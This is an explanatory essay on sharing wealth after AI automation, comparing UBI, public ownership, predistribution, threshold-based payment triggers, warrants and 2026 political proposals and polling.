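*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) argues against fatalism about redistribution mainly on the grounds that almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor earns little, such as the elderly and disabled. Each rich taxpayer keeps paying partly because the others fund a legal system that punishes cheats, and this arrangement could last indefinitely. But pensions have support that payments to the jobless might lack, because workers expect to grow old and many have parents who draw a pension. The owners of a fully automated economy would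 have little reason to expect ever to need a universal basic income.

Spreading ownership would give people a claim on income that does not depend on a yearly budget. Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control they give citizens. Under a UBI, citizens can only vote on taxes and regulation. A public fund also gives the state a shareholder's rights, and UBC gives those rights to individuals. For the most control, they imagine "kill switches" that would let each citizen shut down some piece of equipment, much as a striking worker withholds labor. *The benevolence of the butcher* similarly suggests giving everyone part of a digital key that AI systems would need before obeying an order. Such devices would restore some bargaining power, but they could also let saboteurs stop a power grid, and a government strong enough to ignore property rights might disable them.

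### Acting before or after displacement

Workers have much more power to demand a replacement for wages while they still have jobs and can strike, but they have little immediate reason to do so until they lose those jobs.

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, favor what they call predistribution, in which governments spread skills, access to computing and shares in AI companies before inequality grows, instead of taxing the winners later. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. They warn that a UBI introduced after labor markets had collapsed would leave recipients too weak to keep it adequate. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) also favors acting now, by strengthening unions and social insurance, though it blames inequality on employers' excessive power rather than AI.

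The case for waiting is that nobody knows how large the problem will be. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects as highly uncertain. High taxes imposed too early could discourage investment, and the problem they were meant to solve might never come. The money for a widespread UBI may also arrive late. Drago and Laine cite modeling in which growth becomes fast enough to fund one only with general-purpose robots, and software might already have displaced many office workers by then.

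Norway asserted its rights over North Sea oil before the industry was rich enough to resist, while Russia sold its best companies when it was desperate for money and the buyers were already powerful. These cases suggest that governments should acquire ownership and strengthen limits on rulers early, but can leave large cash payments until output has grown. Governments could also build a register of everyone entitled to payments early on, to avoid delays like those in the American pandemic payments.

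### Payments that start automatically

A trigger is a rule that a government adopts in advance and that takes effect when some statistic crosses a threshold. For example, a law could say that whenever workers' share of national income falls below 50%, every adult receives

yearly payment = (50% − labor share) × national income / number of adults

If the payment were based on employee compensation, which is now 49.6% of gross domestic income, each American adult would get about $470 a year. If that share fell to 40% and total income stayed the same, the payment would be about $11,900 a year, or nearly $1,000 a month. Legislators could agree to such a rule without agreeing on whether AI will replace workers, because the rule would cost little if AI did not replace them.

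The effect of such a law depends on which statistic it uses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labor's share is still above 50%, so a law that used it would pay nothing. Labor's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did for years before ChatGPT. And a national figure can miss concentrated harm, such as weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI while total employment grew.

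In 2026, politicians proposed tying redistribution to labor market measures. Fortune (2026) describes a House bill from Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee that would tax major AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and spend the money on jobs in fields such as construction and child care. The tax would also rise in an ordinary recession, and it would not respond to people who had given up looking for work, because they don't count as unemployed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress, proposed direct payments that would begin after a lasting fall in labor force participation, a squeeze on wages in industries exposed to AI, or productivity growth without matching job growth, according to Particle's *New York Candidate Unveils ‘AI Dividend’ Tied to Measured Job Loss*. Several indicators are less likely to mislead than one, but an aging population also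 lowers participation.

A trigger can also switch off too soon. American states can offer extra weeks of unemployment benefits when their unemployment rate is high and has risen from recent years. In 2012 most states lost those weeks while the national rate was still around 8%, because unemployment had been high for so long that it was no longer rising. Displacement by AI could be permanent, so a trigger for it should use a fixed threshold.

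Bores also suggested warrants, which would let the government buy shares in AI companies at a price set in advance. Suppose it could buy a tenth of a company at today's value of $1 trillion. If the company grew to $10 trillion, the government could pay $100 billion for shares worth $1 trillion. If the company failed, the government would not buy. Warrants would therefore secure a claim early without requiring a correct forecast, but companies would have to agree to grant them or be required to by law.

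Later legislators can override any automatic trigger for payments, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend formula. A trigger starts payments without a vote, but a constitutional guarantee or widely held shares would be harder to cancel.

### Public opinion and politics in 2026

In 2026, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate in Texas, made an AI dividend the center of his economic platform, as Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*. He argued that AI companies had built their products on other people's ideas and owed those people "royalty checks".

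Most Americans in a July poll supported taking half of AI companies' stock, but that support might fall once people hear opponents describe the drawbacks. CSAIP, a group that works on policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 ideas, including taxes on AI, a national wealth fund and wage insurance, and presented arguments for and against them. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports growing anxiety about job losses but no consensus on what to do, and warns that some policies large enough to address the problem would struggle to win support.

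Anthropic has proposed a framework for American policy that sorts measures into tiers by how much disruption AI causes. Only the highest tier addresses what happens if work no longer provides income. Starting with modest measures makes agreement easier, but it delays the hardest decisions until workers may have the least power to influence them.
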